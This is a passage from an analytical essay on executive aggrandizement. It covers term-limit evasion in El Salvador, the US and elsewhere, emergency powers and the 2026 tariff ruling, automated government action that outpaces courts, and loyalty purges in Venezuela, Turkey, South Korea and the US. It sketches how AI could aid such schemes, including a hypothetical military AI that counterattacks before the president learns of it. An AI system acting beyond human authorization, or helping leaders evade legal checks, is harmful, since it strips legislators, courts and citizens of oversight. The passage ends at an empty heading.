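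Bukele's party made him its candidate in June 2026, according to La Nación's *Bukele buscará un tercer mandato consecutivo en 2027 en El Salvador* (2026). He registered with the electoral tribunal in November for a term that would last until 2033, according to Diario Co Latino's *Bukele busca quedarse en el poder hasta 2033* (2026). El Mostrador's *Bukele dice que “necesitamos seis años más” en el poder* (2026) quotes him as saying "we need six more years" (translated). Salbert (2026), in *Bukele busca 3º mandato após mudar regra que limitava reeleição*, calls him the favourite for the February 2027 vote.

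Panamá América's *Nayib Bukele busca tercer mandato y defiende reelección indefinida* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Bukele defended indefinite re-election against criticism from the president of WOLA, a human rights group in Washington. When the amendment passed, he had argued that most developed countries let their head of government stand again without limit. This is true, but most of those countries have prime ministers, whom parliament can dismiss at any time, and Salvadoran legislators have no such power over Bukele.

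### Third-term arguments in the United States

The Twenty-Second Amendment to the US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Trump won in 2016 and 2024. In August 2026 he said that "the law is very strong" on this point, but he did not answer when a reporter asked whether that meant no, according to Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026). Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, had said in June that there would be "a couple of alternatives".

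Trump's statements about a third term conflict. In October, von Lehe (2026) reported in *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power* that Trump believes he has the right to run. But according to Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*, he acknowledged on a podcast before the November midterm elections that the amendment prevents it. Michael Gerhardt, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told Roll Call that he thinks Trump is "just messing with people". Trump has taken no concrete legal step towards a third term, so his remarks would not count as an attempt in Versteeg and colleagues' study.

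Supporters could try to amend the Constitution. In January 2025 Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment allowing a third term for presidents whose first two were not consecutive, which would make Trump eligible but not Barack Obama. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so passing one is practically impossible.

The other arguments rely on the wording of the Twenty-Second Amendment, which limits how often someone may be *elected* president but not how long they may serve. A two-term president might therefore run for vice president and take over when the new president resigns. The usual objection is that the Twelfth Amendment bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible" to be president from becoming vice president. Defenders reply that a two-term president is only barred from election and remains eligible to serve. No court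 has decided the question.

Law professors have discussed such schemes for years. Peabody's *The Twice and Future President Revisited* discusses "constitutional end runs", and Mulholland's *The Twice and Future President* (2025) discusses the "Trump 2028" version. The introduction to *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* describes a proposal by Akhil Amar of Yale in which two politicians could take turns as president and vice president, allowing one of them to hold power for up to 16 years. Trump has already won two presidential elections, so only the vice-presidential part of that plan could still help him. It would also require a running mate willing to resign after winning and courts willing to accept the argument.

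### What AI could do at each stage

**Finding precedents.** Courts in Nicaragua (2009), Honduras (2015) and Bolivia (2017) accepted the claim that term limits violate human rights. In an afternoon, a language model could collect such rulings from many countries, translate them and adapt their reasoning to another constitution. It could also find foreign laws for a leader to cite in public, as Bukele did.

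A government could use AI to write dozens of versions of an amendment, each aimed at a different group of undecided legislators. Malawi's experience suggests that redrafting may not always win enough votes. In July 2002, a proposal to abolish President Bakili Muluzi's term limit fell three votes short. His allies then proposed adding only one term, but public opinion had turned against him, and the second bill never left committee because opposition parties that had backed the first refused to support it.

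Judges' votes are partly predictable even without modern language models. In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a statistical model that correctly predicted about 70 percent of US Supreme Court outcomes over two centuries, using only information available before each decision. A forecast would be most useful when a court is closely divided, and would add little if the president had chosen all the judges.

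**Filing cases.** Ortega brought his case in Nicaragua together with more than 100 mayors who also faced term limits. In Costa Rica, supporters of former president Óscar Arias challenged the ban on re-election and lost in 2000, then won in 2003 on largely similar grounds. AI would make it easier to file many such cases with different plaintiffs and arguments. If the courts could not decide them all before a registration deadline, the delay would help the leader if election officials kept the leader's name on the ballot in the meantime, and hurt if they removed it.

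### How well AI does legal work, and which governments use it

Randomised trials give better evidence than lawyers' own impressions. In the 2025 study *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six realistic legal tasks, either without AI or with one of two AI tools. Both tools raised productivity substantially in five of the six tasks, but work done with one of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, contained more invented material than work done without AI. Today's models are much stronger than those in the trial. Invented citations were still a problem in 2025, when researcher Damien Charlotin catalogued hundreds of court decisions that dealt with them.

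Some governments already use AI to write or review rules:

- The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI draft laws and suggest amendments, and expects this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Its federal assembly is only advisory, so no elected legislature can hold up a bill that AI has drafted quickly.
- In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the US government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had built an AI tool to identify regulations for repeal. At the housing department the tool had reviewed more than 1,000 sections of regulations in under two weeks, though an employee said that it made errors.
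- The US Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, according to a January 2026 report by ProPublica. Its chief lawyer told staff that the rules only had to be "good enough".

These projects concern ordinary laws and regulations. There appears to be no documented case of a leader using AI to evade a term limit. Versteeg and colleagues' cases end in 2018, before language models could draft a usable statute. The models could do so by the time of Bukele's 2025 amendment, but his party had nearly all the seats and needed little help with a short text. A government lawyer could also use a chatbot without anyone outside the office finding out, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence against routine use.

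### Do leaders lack arguments or votes?

Friendly judges and legislators seem to matter far more than clever arguments. Versteeg and colleagues write that a president who controls the judges does not need a sound legal argument. In 2015, Burundi's Constitutional Court accepted that President Pierre Nkurunziza's first term did not count because the legislature had chosen him rather than the voters. The wording of the constitution gave that argument some support, but the court's vice president had fled the country shortly before the ruling, citing death threats. In the study, only one attempt to get around term limits through the courts failed, because it reached judges outside the country. Guyana's appeal court had accepted a challenge to the term limit on behalf of a former president, but the Caribbean Court of Justice overturned the decision.

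Better legal work could still matter where a court is independent and closely divided, as in Colombia. The Constitutional Court rejected Uribe's referendum by seven votes to two because of procedural mistakes, which more careful lawyers might have avoided. But it also held, by five votes to four, that a third term would effectively replace the constitution, which only a constituent assembly could do. To win, Uribe's lawyers would have needed to avoid the procedural mistakes and persuade one more judge on the second question.

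The best reply to the objection is that cheap legal work lets a leader try many routes at once, and only one has to work. All nine attempts in the study that combined strategies succeeded. If each had the average two-in-three chance, all nine would succeed less than 3 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But powerful presidents may have more strategies available, and they may succeed because of their power rather than because they combine strategies.

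Trying many legal routes helps a leader most when different people decide them, as when Morales lost a referendum and then won in court. If a leader tries ten routes, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. If the same unsympathetic judges decide all ten, that chance may stay close to 10 percent.

Opponents can use the same tools to challenge each move, and repeated attempts can wear out the public's patience. Compaoré removed Burkina Faso's term limit in 1997, then successfully argued that a new one adopted in 2000 did not apply to his earlier terms. When he tried to extend his rule again in 2014, crowds tired of years of such schemes burned the parliament building.

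## Emergency powers and action too fast for courts

Getting around a term limit usually takes months of votes and lawsuits, which gives opponents time to organise, but a declared emergency takes effect at once. The leader announces that the country faces a threat too urgent for ordinary procedure, and gains powers that would normally need approval from the legislature or a court. Depending on the country, these may include ruling by decree, banning protests, detaining people or seizing property.

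Nine in ten modern constitutions have emergency provisions, according to *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022). *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* defines these provisions as the rules on who can declare an emergency, when they can do so, and what powers follow. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classed 115 of the 853 declarations they studied as unlawful, or 13 percent, so a leader can usually get emergency powers without breaking the law. Unlawful declarations were more common where a second legislative chamber had to approve a declaration, perhaps because governments skip the more demanding steps.

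### Inherent and delegated powers

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) traces US presidents' emergency powers to two sources. Presidents claim inherent powers directly from the Constitution. Abraham Lincoln relied on these in the Civil War when he blockaded Southern ports and spent money Congress had not authorised. Congress grants delegated powers in advance by statute. Franklin Roosevelt used one to close every bank in the country in March 1933.

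When a president relies on a statute, judges can decide whether it covers what the president did, and Congress can later rewrite it. If a president instead claims power under the Constitution and wins in court, an ordinary law may not be enough to take that power back. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman claimed inherent power to seize the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

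Truman's defeat was unusual. The Court upheld Lincoln's blockade, the order that forced Japanese Americans from their homes in the Second World War, and the travel ban of Donald Trump's first term. Judges often see only the intelligence that the government chooses to show them, and they may fear that blocking a necessary measure will lead to deaths. The Court took more than 73 years to say that its wartime ruling against Fred Korematsu, a Japanese American who had defied the removal order, was gravely wrong. It did so in 2018, in the decision that upheld the travel ban.

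### Do emergencies damage democracy?

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), they described using V-Dem's expert ratings to identify 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down, matching these with records of declared emergencies, and adjusting for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

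The 75 percent is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 4 percent chance of eroding without an emergency (an invented figure), it would have a 7 percent chance with one. Even if the estimate is right, most democracies could therefore go through an emergency without eroding.

Whether the emergency causes the decline is much less certain. A war or a wave of terrorism can lead a government to declare an emergency and also harm democracy in other ways. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism does most of its damage by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics. Leaders who already mean to weaken their opponents may also be quicker to declare an emergency. Only about half of the world's governments declared one over COVID-19 in the first half of 2020, so the threat alone doesn't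 explain the choice.

In the 2019 version of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney call emergencies a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy that may also worsen the illness. That version put the increase at 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same years, which suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on method.

Counting declared emergencies also misses leaders who get similar powers without declaring one. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government in India used many presidential orders in a way that amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

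After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared a state of emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. Lührmann and Rooney wrote that by early 2019 his government had used its emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups.

### Would AI make emergencies permanent?

Rozenshtein argues that emergency powers have been tolerable mainly because wars and crises end. He expects AI to change that by letting foreign attackers find weaknesses and automate attacks on power grids, banks and water systems at a scale defenders cannot match. The threat would then never quite go away. In his example, a president responds to such an attack with AI that monitors all network traffic and screens financial transactions. The crisis passes within 48 hours, but the surveillance stays on, ready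 for the next emergency.

This argument is weakest in its claim that emergencies used to be temporary. Rozenshtein himself counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. France's emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted almost two years, and parliament then put several of its powers into ordinary law. Emergencies can therefore become nearly permanent without AI. Most of the American emergencies, however, authorise sanctions on foreigners and have little effect on domestic opponents. Rozenshtein's prediction is more plausible for AI-driven attacks on domestic networks, because they would give a president a reason to keep emergency powers that apply to everyone in the country.

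Legislatures can end an emergency quickly if their vote binds the leader. South Korea's Assembly did so within hours of Yoon's declaration. The US Congress originally had a similar power, but since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chadha* it has needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but only because Joe Biden signed the resolution.

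### The ruling on emergency tariffs

American courts recently limited a president's emergency powers in a case worth well over $100 billion. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, lets a president "regulate" or prohibit imports after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Between February and April 2025, Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit and became the first president to use the act for tariffs, which he imposed on imports from nearly every trading partner.

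On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the majority could find no statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The government had argued that a president who may ban imports may also take the smaller step of taxing them. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the government that tariffs are one way to regulate imports. The majority also noted that all sides accepted that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the case depended on what Congress had delegated.

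Rozenshtein had said four months earlier that courts defer "almost automatically" in emergencies, and used these tariffs as an example of emergency power. The ruling shows that he overstated this deference, at least for economic measures that rest on a statute. But Sherman and Whitehurst (2026) report in *Takeaways from Supreme Court term* that Trump's power grew over the term as a whole, despite his defeats on tariffs, birthright citizenship and the firing of a Federal Reserve governor.

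The ruling also came late. Lower courts had found the tariffs unlawful in 2025 but paused their decisions during the appeals, so the government kept collecting them until the Supreme Court ruled.

Trump then imposed a 10 percent worldwide tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, although government lawyers had earlier told a court that this law had no obvious application to trade deficits. The Court of International Trade found the new tariff illegal in May. On 11 June an appeals court let the government keep collecting it and thought the government was likely to win, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). Section 122 tariffs last only 150 days unless Congress extends them, and this one then had about six weeks left, which shows that a president can keep a short-term measure in force for most of its term before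 the courts finish reviewing it.

The trade court has also upheld one of Trump's uses of IEEPA. Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reports that the court let him end duty-free treatment of low-value goods.

In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring one of the tariff cases, calls on Congress to start limiting the emergency powers that presidents have accumulated rather than rely only on judges.

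### Who decides that a threat exists

The Supreme Court settled the tariff case by deciding what "regulate" means, without deciding whether drugs or the trade deficit were an unusual and extraordinary threat. Courts seldom question a president's judgment about such threats. That deference would matter more if AI made the judgment, and Rozenshtein warns that "the president's own AI systems might soon be the ones assessing threats" and deciding what counts as an emergency.

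He gives no case in which this has happened, but it could. Suppose a system rates the probability that an intrusion is the start of an attack, and officials treat any score above 90 percent as an emergency. If the White House lowers the threshold to 60 percent, the number of emergencies rises even though nothing abroad has changed. A judge who sees only the score would have little basis for rejecting it.

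Leaders already have a reason to exaggerate threats. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, a dissertation that draws on 147 constitutions, finds that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to foment conflict. To test whether the powers cause conflict, it uses differences in how specific the constitutions are, assuming that specificity affects conflict only by shaping those powers.

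A president can also declare an emergency without any AI, and against the advice of analysts. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, saying that Venezuela's government was behind the gang's activities in the United States. The National Intelligence Council, which brings together the views of US intelligence agencies, concluded in April that the government was probably not directing those activities. Its memo became public and opponents cited it in court. An AI system set up to confirm the president's view would produce no such memo. Since presidents can already declare a threat without AI, the main danger is that evidence contradicting them would no longer be produced.

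In Rozenshtein's most detailed scenario, a foreign military's AI probes the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. Within a second, an American system decides to counterattack, and within three minutes it has disabled foreign air defences. The president does not learn of it until breakfast. This would bypass the president as well as Congress and the courts, so it is a poor example of a leader gaining personal control, unless the president had written the standing orders with that result in mind.

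### When the government acts before a judge can

Speed is a separate problem that doesn't depend on a declared emergency. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter warn in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) that AI could let the government act so quickly, and in so many places at once, that courts cannot stop an illegal action before it is complete. Injured people would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to get, especially from the federal government, and may not repair the damage.

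Even without AI, officials can sometimes act before a judge can stop them. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelans it was deporting under the Alien Enemies Act. Two planes already in the air continued to El Salvador, where the men spent about four months in prison. The government argued that his order didn't cover people who had already left US territory, and the Supreme Court later lifted it because the men had sued in the wrong court.

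That spring, a small team at Immigration and Customs Enforcement also ran about 1.3 million foreign students' names through a criminal records database and ended thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status. Students sued across the country, and many judges ordered the agency to restore the records. On 25 April the government said it would reactivate them, but some students had left the country by then.

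Automation would change the timing. Suppose a president orders an agency to cancel food benefits for 100,000 households in districts that voted for the opposition, without the legally required notice and hearing. The agency's system starts at 10 p.m. on a Friday and cancels ten cases a second.

| Stage | When | Hours after the start |
|---|---|---|
| The system cancels the last case | Saturday, 12:47 a.m. | Just under 3 |
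| Families find that their payment cards don't work | Saturday morning | About 12 |
| Lawyers find plaintiffs, gather evidence and file a lawsuit | Monday, noon | 62 |
| A judge issues a temporary order | Tuesday, 6 p.m. | 92 |
| The agency restores the records, if it complies promptly | Thursday, 6 p.m. | 140 |
| Families recover missed payments and other losses | Weeks or months later, or never | – |

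Suppose 100 officials do the same work by hand, each cancelling six cases an hour for eight hours a day. They would need about 21 working days. If a judge stopped them at the end of the fourth day, they would have cancelled 19,200 cases, and 80,800 households would still have their benefits. The same order would come too late to prevent any of the automated cancellations. Some officials might also refuse or tell a reporter what they were doing, which could bring the case to court sooner.

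Faster courts would help only a little. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the government, and lawyers could use AI to draft a lawsuit within an hour. But nobody can sue over a secret cancellation until they find out about it, and the system finishes while most of the families are asleep.

The judge's order might also cover only some of the households. In June 2025 the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who are not parties to a case, so the lawyers would probably need to bring a class action on behalf of them all.

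Automation can also speed up the repair. If the agency kept a copy of the old records, its system could restore them in another three hours, but it could not undo an eviction or a week of missed meals. How fast the agency acted would also depend on the executive that cancelled the benefits.

The tariff refunds show how long repayment can take even after the highest court has ruled. *American importers are one step closer to receiving $166 billion* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the government owed that sum to more than 330,000 importers and had repaid over $115 billion by August, six months after the decision. Thousands of importers, many of them small businesses, were still waiting in November because of technical errors, missing paperwork or a lack of lawyers. Customs officials also delayed one phase of the refund system to avoid mistakenly affecting other duties, according to Law360's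 *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'*.

A trade court judge ordered refunds for every importer, but government lawyers said he overstepped his authority by including companies that never sued, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). Importers at least have customs records of what they paid, and the government can return the money with interest.

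## Loyalty screening and mass purges

A leader who expects officials to refuse an illegal order can try to find and remove them before giving it. Loyalty screening means sorting officials or officers by their presumed political allegiance to decide whom to hire, promote or remove. Montesinos used personal acquaintance and blackmail to control Peru's army this way. Governments have since used databases and spreadsheets covering hundreds of thousands of people or more.

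Loyalty screening differs from security vetting, which checks whether someone in a sensitive job might leak secrets or give in to blackmail. Vetting officials look at debts, criminal convictions and ties to foreign governments, and how the person votes is not supposed to matter. Loyalty screening also differs from lawful political appointment, in which the law openly reserves certain posts for people the leader trusts. A US president fills about 4,000 such posts, and most of these appointees expect to leave when the president does. Loyalty screening does the most damage when it reaches posts that the law reserves for people chosen on merit.

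A purge based on screening has four steps. Officials collect signals of allegiance, such as petition signatures, bank records or emails. They turn these into a list or a score, remove or sideline the people it identifies, and fill the empty posts with people they trust or, perhaps, with AI. Data and software mostly make it easier to collect the signals and produce the list or score. Removing people still depends on employment law and on whether courts enforce it.

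### Venezuela's list of petition signers

Between late 2002 and the end of 2003, opponents of President Hugo Chávez organised three petitions for a vote on removing him. More than 4.7 million people signed at least one. The third petition forced a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59 percent.

Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, posted the signers' names on his website, saying he wanted to let people check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. Chávez was more threatening, and said on national television that the name of anyone who signed would be "registered for history".

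In the spring of 2004, the names from the third petition appeared in a program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. Users could enter a voter's identity card number to see whether that person had signed, their address, and whether they took part in several government social programmes. Whoever built it had therefore combined the electoral register with government welfare records. After the recall vote, the program spread widely through the public sector.

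Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, obtained the program and used it to measure what happened to the signers. They matched voters to people in Venezuela's national household survey by district, birth date and sex, for a sample of almost 146,000 people, and compared signers with non-signers from 1997 to 2006.

Before the recall vote, the gap between signers and everyone else was roughly constant. In 2005 and 2006 the signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. (In the version that Hsieh and colleagues published in 2011, the fall in employment is 1.3 points.) The share of signers with public sector jobs fell by 1.7 points, or roughly a tenth, and the share in informal work rose.

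Comparing the petitions gives the best evidence that the program itself did the harm. People who signed the third one, and so appeared in Maisanta, lost around 9 percent of their earnings. Those who signed only the first or second had no measurable loss, although their names had been on Tascón's website too. Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether earnings had fallen for all educated workers, or for everyone in the occupations that signers tended to have. Non-signers with the same schooling or in the same occupations had no clear loss.

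The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because third-petition signers had already lost about 3 percent of their earnings in 2003–04, mostly before the program spread, although the government could find many of their names online by then. The survey also can't show whether any particular manager looked up an employee before dismissing them. In a separate survey of 1,248 people in 2008, 24 percent of those who had changed jobs because of a layoff said they were laid off for their political opinions. They may have been wrong about the reason, but their answers fit the earnings data.

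### Turkey after the 2016 coup attempt

The Turkish government blamed the failed coup of July 2016 on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher in the United States who had once been an ally of President Erdoğan's party. It then looked for people it believed were hiding their allegiance to him. Gülen's movement had run schools and other organisations legally for years, so a great many people had some connection with it.

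*Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) reports that the Turkish government dismissed 125,678 public servants by emergency decree. Officials compiled the lists of people to dismiss from newspaper subscriptions, union membership, children's schools, social media contacts, tips from colleagues or neighbours, and deposits at Bank Asya, which they linked to the Gülen movement.

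The navy built a system for scoring military officers that became known as the FETÖ-meter, after the government's name for the movement. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı designed it as an Excel spreadsheet and called it a "decision support program". A unit in the navy's personnel department ran it from September 2016. Yaycı said getting data was easy because his unit only had to send a written request. According to the state news agency, the unit gathered records, including 19 million lines of banking data, from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies, and profiled at least 810,000 people.

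The unit gave each person points under dozens of headings. A journalist close to the government published the scorecard in 2018, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine. These are some of the entries:

| What the officer had done | Points |
|---|---|
| Used or downloaded the messaging app ByLock | 4 |
| Donated to an organisation that the government later closed | 3 |
| Had a relative whom the government dismissed by decree | 0.05–2.5 |
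| Held an account at Bank Asya | 0.05–2 |
| Studied at the academy for general staff officers | 0.15–0.7 |
| Received high marks from superiors | 0.2–0.6 |
| Won early promotion | 0.1–0.3 |
| Served in a NATO post or another post abroad | 0.1–0.3 |
| Graduated with high grades | 0.1–0.2 |
| Married after a short engagement or none | 0.05 |

Officers with less than one point were to be monitored, and those with between one and two investigated. At two points they faced suspension or dismissal, and at three they faced dismissal. If the points add up, an officer with no known link to Gülen could reach 2.1 through the academy, good marks, early promotion, a foreign post and high grades alone.

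Treating success as a possible sign of inside help had some logic, since Turkish prosecutors have accused the movement of stealing exam questions and promoting its own people. But the spreadsheet could not distinguish an officer who had cheated from one who was good at the job.

Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten dismissed naval officers, all of whom now live in Europe as refugees or asylum seekers and deny any link to the movement. Five had received promotions or important assignments between the coup attempt and their dismissal. Interviews with ten people in this position can't show how accurate the system was overall. Turkut and Yıldız also write that every military dismissal was based on the FETÖ-meter, which seems to conflict with their footnote that the land forces used a different system. The scorecard itself, which nobody disputes, is stronger evidence against its use.

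#### The ByLock evidence

Using the encrypted app ByLock scored four points, which was enough by itself for dismissal. Turkish courts also treated it as enough for a prison sentence. They held that Gülen's followers had built the app only for their own use, so anyone who had used it could be convicted of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation.

The lists of ByLock users contained errors. In December 2017 Ankara prosecutors found that another app had connected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their owners' knowledge, according to DW's *Turkey to review over 10,000 arrested coup suspects* (2017). The chief prosecutor said the movement had arranged this to hide its real users, and he would seek the release of nearly 1,000 people unless there was other evidence against them. By then the police had arrested some 23,000 people partly because of ByLock.

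Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher from Kayseri, was sentenced in 2017 to six years and three months in prison, mainly for using the app. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in September 2023, by 11 votes to six, that Turkey had punished him without a proper basis in law (*Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences*, 2023). Turkish law required proof that he knew the organisation's aims and intended to further them, but the Turkish courts had presumed his guilt from his use of the app, regardless of what his messages said or who received them.

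The judges also found, by 16 votes to one, that his trial was unfair. The Turkish courts never explained why he could not see the raw data about himself, refused to send it to an independent expert, and did not respond to his point that the intelligence services had issued inconsistent lists of ByLock users. He had also argued that anyone could download ByLock from public app stores or websites until early 2016.

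Turkey argued that the state of emergency justified its measures. The court accepted that the situation had been grave, but the ban on punishment without law applies even in an emergency. Euronews (2023) reported that Justice Minister Yılmaz Tunç called it "unacceptable" for the court to re-examine evidence that Turkish judges at every level had found sufficient.

Turkish courts had many similar cases. The authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users, and 8,500 related complaints were pending at the European Court of Human Rights when it ruled. In July 2025, the court found the same violations in 239 more complaints, according to its *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2025).

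In May 2026 the court went further in the case of Şaban Yasak, a supervisor in a network of Gülen-linked student mentors. Turkish judges had convicted him using witness testimony, a bank deposit of 2,000 lira, his employment record and logs of his phone contacts. Yeşil (2026), in *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*, explains that the court again found no proof of criminal intent, so its objection is not limited to ByLock. Seven judges dissented on this point because they thought the majority was reweighing evidence, which is a task for national courts.

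All these judgments concern criminal convictions, so they don't by themselves return anyone to a government job. The first came seven years after the dismissals began.

### South Korea's files on generals

South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command could legally run background checks throughout the armed forces, which made it easy to turn vetting into loyalty screening. Critics had long accused it of abusing that power for political ends, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea’s Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years*.

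On 14 August 2026 prosecutors charged the command's former head, Yeo In-hyung, with abuse of power. They say he had his staff list senior officers with ties to the Democratic Party, then in opposition, and used the list to hold back their careers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Files Additional Charges Against Yeo Inhyeong Over Military ‘Blacklist’*. The newspaper also reported that the files recorded generals' political leanings and hometowns, and that the command used them for its reports on promotions and assignments. Hometowns suggest political loyalties in South Korea because the south-west votes heavily for the Democratic Party and much of the south-east for its conservative rivals.

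Prosecutors link the files to Yoon's martial law. Yeo's staff prepared a document on generals between March and September 2024, and prosecutors allege it was meant to keep the commanders who would lead the operation in their posts and block the promotion of officers who opposed it. Yeo is also accused of ordering checks on the inclinations of about 25 military judges in October 2024, according to Financial News' *‘DCC Blacklist’ Yeo In-hyung* (2026).

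Yeo denies that the document was preparation for martial law and says that a former defence minister, Shin Won-sik, ordered it, which Shin denies. Yeo also points out that the document listed General Kang Ho-pil as a candidate for chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff even though Kang opposed martial law. That is a fair point against the prosecutors' account, but one name does not show how the command treated everyone else. Yeo's trial was under way in September, so the allegations about the list remain unproven.

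If these claims are true, the screening did not reach far enough down the ranks to catch the colonels and lieutenant colonels who stalled that night. A counterintelligence office can read the files of a few hundred generals by hand. Reading the files of several thousand colonels is a much bigger job, but a language model could do it cheaply.

The government that followed Yoon's has abolished the counterintelligence command. Bahk (2026) reported in *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command* that the plan would end the collection of intelligence on military personnel. In August, the defence ministry replaced the command with a restructured organisation (Bahk, 2026, *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters*).

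### The United States, 2025–26

There appears to be no confirmed case of the US government using AI to score its employees' loyalty. The government has used AI to process employees' emails and has also made some employees easier to dismiss.

In January 2025 the Trump administration sent federal workers an email headed "Fork in the Road", which offered them deferred resignation and said the government wanted employees who were "reliable, loyal, trustworthy". Wired reported in May that staff of DOGE, the cost-cutting team, had used Meta's language model Llama 2 to sort the replies. Employees accepted the offer by replying with the word "resign", so the sorting was mostly clerical.

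A month later, employees had to list what they had done the previous week. NBC News, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that a language model would read the answers to judge whose work was essential. Elon Musk, who then led DOGE, called the exercise a "pulse check" to see whether workers would respond.

Rozenshtein argues that a model that can judge whether work is essential can also judge "tone, sentiment, loyalty, or dissent". His argument about the technology's capability is sound, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used it that way. He adds that few outside limits would apply, because federal workers have little legal privacy in their work messages and Meta cannot stop the government from using a model that anyone can download.

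The most serious allegation concerns the Environmental Protection Agency. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump appointees had told managers there that DOGE was using AI to look for language hostile to Trump or Musk in staff communications. The agency said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it in personnel decisions with DOGE. It did not directly address whether it was monitoring messages. If the managers passed the warning on, employees could have become more careful about what they wrote even if no such system existed.

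Hiring is better documented, because the government published its plan. From mid-2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had many applicants for ordinary civil service jobs answer short essay questions, including one about how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. After criticism, OPM said that agencies should treat the answers like a cover letter and not reject applicants who left them out. Officials can defend the question as a test of whether applicants understand the job, but the answers also provide the kind of information that a loyalty screen needs.

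#### The new job category

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career officials who influence policy. The Office of Personnel Management published the final rule in February 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 posts, roughly 2 percent of the federal civilian workforce. People in these posts lose the right to appeal dismissal to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board.

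The government says managers find it too hard to dismiss officials who perform badly or obstruct the policies of an elected president. Under the order, employees need not support the president "personally or politically", but must carry out the administration's policies as best they can. As written, the category does not permit loyalty screening. Unions have sued to stop the category, and critics object that a ban on political dismissals gives little protection to someone who cannot appeal to an independent board.

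#### Senior officers

In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the head of the navy and the air force's second-ranking general and began replacing the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. In April Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, the director of the National Security Agency, after the activist Laura Loomer urged him to. She said publicly that Haugh was disloyal.

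The law lets a president replace the chairman at any time, and Hegseth said Trump was choosing the right people to carry out his policies. There is no public evidence that AI played any part. The removal of the military's lawyers deserves more attention than it got, because officers rely on them to say whether an order is legal. Hegseth said he did not want them to be "roadblocks" to a president's orders. In Seoul, objections from Yeo's legal officers and the 1st Corps' legal director were among the obstacles to martial law.

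#### What courts have done

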